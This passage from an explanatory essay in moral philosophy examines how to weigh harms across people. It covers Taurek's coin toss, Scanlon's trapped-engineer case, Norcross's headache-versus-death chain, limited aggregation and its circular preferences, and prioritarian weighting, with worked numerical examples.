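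Taurek could answer that the newcomer does count, because the coin toss gives that person a 50% chance of being saved. He could also deny that there was a tie to break, because a rescuer who is torn between the first two people may not find their claims exactly equal.

Taurek's view faces a more practical problem when groups overlap. Suppose a boat can save Ann and Ben together, Carl alone, or Ann alone. The crew are on their way to Ann and Ben when they learn that they could save Carl instead. They toss a coin and, as a result, head for Carl. Then Ben becomes unreachable, but they could still turn back for Ann. They toss again and, as a result, go back for her. Each toss follows Taurek's rule for two separate groups, but Ben dies and nobody is better off than under the original plan. Taurek admits in a footnote that it isn't obvious how his view should handle this set of options. *Don't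 Count on Taurek* argues more generally that his view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

Tossing a coin also loses more lives on average as the larger group grows. With one person against five, it saves three people on average, while always choosing the larger group saves five. John Sanders applies the rule to one person against ten billion, where the ten billion would have an even chance of dying.

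### A football match and a trapped engineer

Scanlon's best-known case makes adding look much worse. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait, but the pain will go on. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

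If a score gives each viewer's disappointment a fixed value and adds these values up, enough viewers will always outweigh Jones. If his hour of pain is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of the match, 1,000,001 viewers are enough, and World Cup matches attract far more than that. Giving each disappointment a smaller value only raises the number of viewers needed. In general, if a minor harm has a badness of h and a major one has a badness of D, more than D / h minor harms outweigh the major one.

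The same is true of headaches and deaths. In the English value set for health states, slight pain reduces the value of a year by 0.063 QALYs. A year has 8,760 hours, so an hour with a slight headache loses 0.063 / 8,760, or about 0.0000072 QALYs. The death of someone with 40 healthy years ahead loses 40 QALYs. About 5.6 million hour-long headaches therefore outweigh that death.

Many people find this conclusion absurd, but Alastair Norcross defended it in his 1997 paper *Comparing Harms*. One of his arguments uses a chain of cases. It seems worse for many people to lose both legs than for one person to die, worse for many more to lose one leg than for those people to lose both, and so on through smaller injuries down to mild headaches. If the chain has eight steps and each needs ten times as many people, then 100 million mild headaches are worse than one death.

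Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject part of the chain. They can hold that at some step, no number of slightly smaller harms can outweigh one slightly larger harm. Or they can deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

Norcross also points out that we already trade lives for convenience. A lower speed limit would save lives, but we keep the higher one so that people can travel faster. Similarly, suppose 100 million people each have a headache, and each could drive to a pharmacy at a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal crash. Most would think the trip reasonable, but if all 100 million go, about ten will die.

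One reply is that each driver takes the risk for their own benefit, while Jones gets nothing for his pain. This distinguishes the two cases, but it works less well for speed limits, because faster traffic also kills pedestrians who gain nothing from it.

### Counting only the claims that are close enough

Defenders of limited aggregation want to save five people over one without letting the viewers' combined claims outweigh Jones's. They count a smaller claim only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim competing with it, and then they add up the claims that count. Two deaths outweigh one, and perhaps enough lost legs outweigh one death, but headaches don't count when a life is at stake. Kamm similarly thinks that if a hospital can save either of two lives, and one choice would also cure someone else's sore throat, the sore throat should not break the tie.

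This matches many people's intuitions, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a third as strong as the strongest competing one:

| Option | People helped | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prevent a death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B: save legs | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| C: save fingers | 20 | 15 | 300 |

A leg is close enough to a life to count, so B beats A by 160 to 100. A finger is close enough to a leg, so C beats B by 300 to 160. But a finger isn't close enough to a life, so A beats C. These preferences go in a circle, so no score can reproduce them, even with interaction terms. The same was true of the kidney interviewee who compared years of life first.

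Alex Voorhoeve, who defended a version of limited aggregation in 2014, accepts that the right choice can depend on what else is available. If all three options are open, the life makes the fingers irrelevant, and B is the right choice. If saving the life becomes impossible, the fingers count again and C is the right choice, although nothing about B or C has changed. This is odd, but arguably less odd than letting football fans outweigh Jones.

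The cutoff can also make a one-point difference in harm decisive. With a threshold of a third, four people who each face a harm of 34 outweigh a death, because their total of 136 exceeds the 100 assigned to a death. If each harm were 33, no number of people could outweigh it. Discounting weaker claims gradually would make this change less abrupt, but if every headache keeps a fixed positive value, enough of them will still outweigh a death.

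### Priority for the worse off

Another repair keeps the sum over people but gives extra weight to those who are badly off. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, compares this view, called prioritarianism, with utilitarianism, which adds up well-being directly. A prioritarian first puts each person's well-being through a transformation function, g, and then adds the results:

total = Σ g(w_i)

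Here w_i is the lifetime well-being of person i, and Σ now sums over people. The function g rises but flattens, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. The square root is a simple choice for g.

Suppose we measure lifetime well-being in healthy years, and a treatment would give ten more of them to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. The gain is √30 − √20, or about 1.00, for the younger person and √80 − √70, or about 0.58, for the older one. The 70-year-old would need about 18 extra years to have an equal claim. Age therefore affects the score without having its own weight, and it does so for a reason that people can debate.

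The method needs a meaningful zero. If 100 points were added to everyone's well-being score, the younger person's gain would count only 1.2 times as much as the older person's, instead of 1.7 times. The hospital committee couldn't just take the square root of its scores, because a score of zero means only "worst of those compared".

Priority also changes the headache case only slightly. Suppose the person who would die is 40 and would otherwise reach 80 in good health, and the people with headaches will each have a lifetime total of about 80. With the square root, about 6.5 million headaches outweigh the death, up from 5.6 million. A steeper preference for the worse off would raise the number further, but it would still be finite.

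### What each repair can do

Interaction terms suit the sum over attributes. They are the natural choice when happiness matters differently for different people, or when dependants matter more for one age group than another. A scorer who needs only a few interaction terms can still explain the result. These terms don't settle how to compare Jones with the viewers. Priority addresses the complaint that a plain sum ignores who gets the benefits. Priority with the square root also narrows, but doesn't close, the gap that disabled patients object to when a treatment saves lives without removing a disability.

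Unlike either of these, constraints applied before scoring can respect the judgement that some things should not be traded. A hospital can refuse to consider killing one patient to obtain organs for five, or exclude minor complaints whenever a life is at stake, and then score what is left. Such constraints are also easy to state in public.

Risk is a problem for a rule that protects lives. If the rule covers any risk, however small, it forbids driving to the pharmacy. If it covers only risks above one in a million, it permits a measure that exposes 100 million people to a risk of one in ten million each, which will kill about ten of them.
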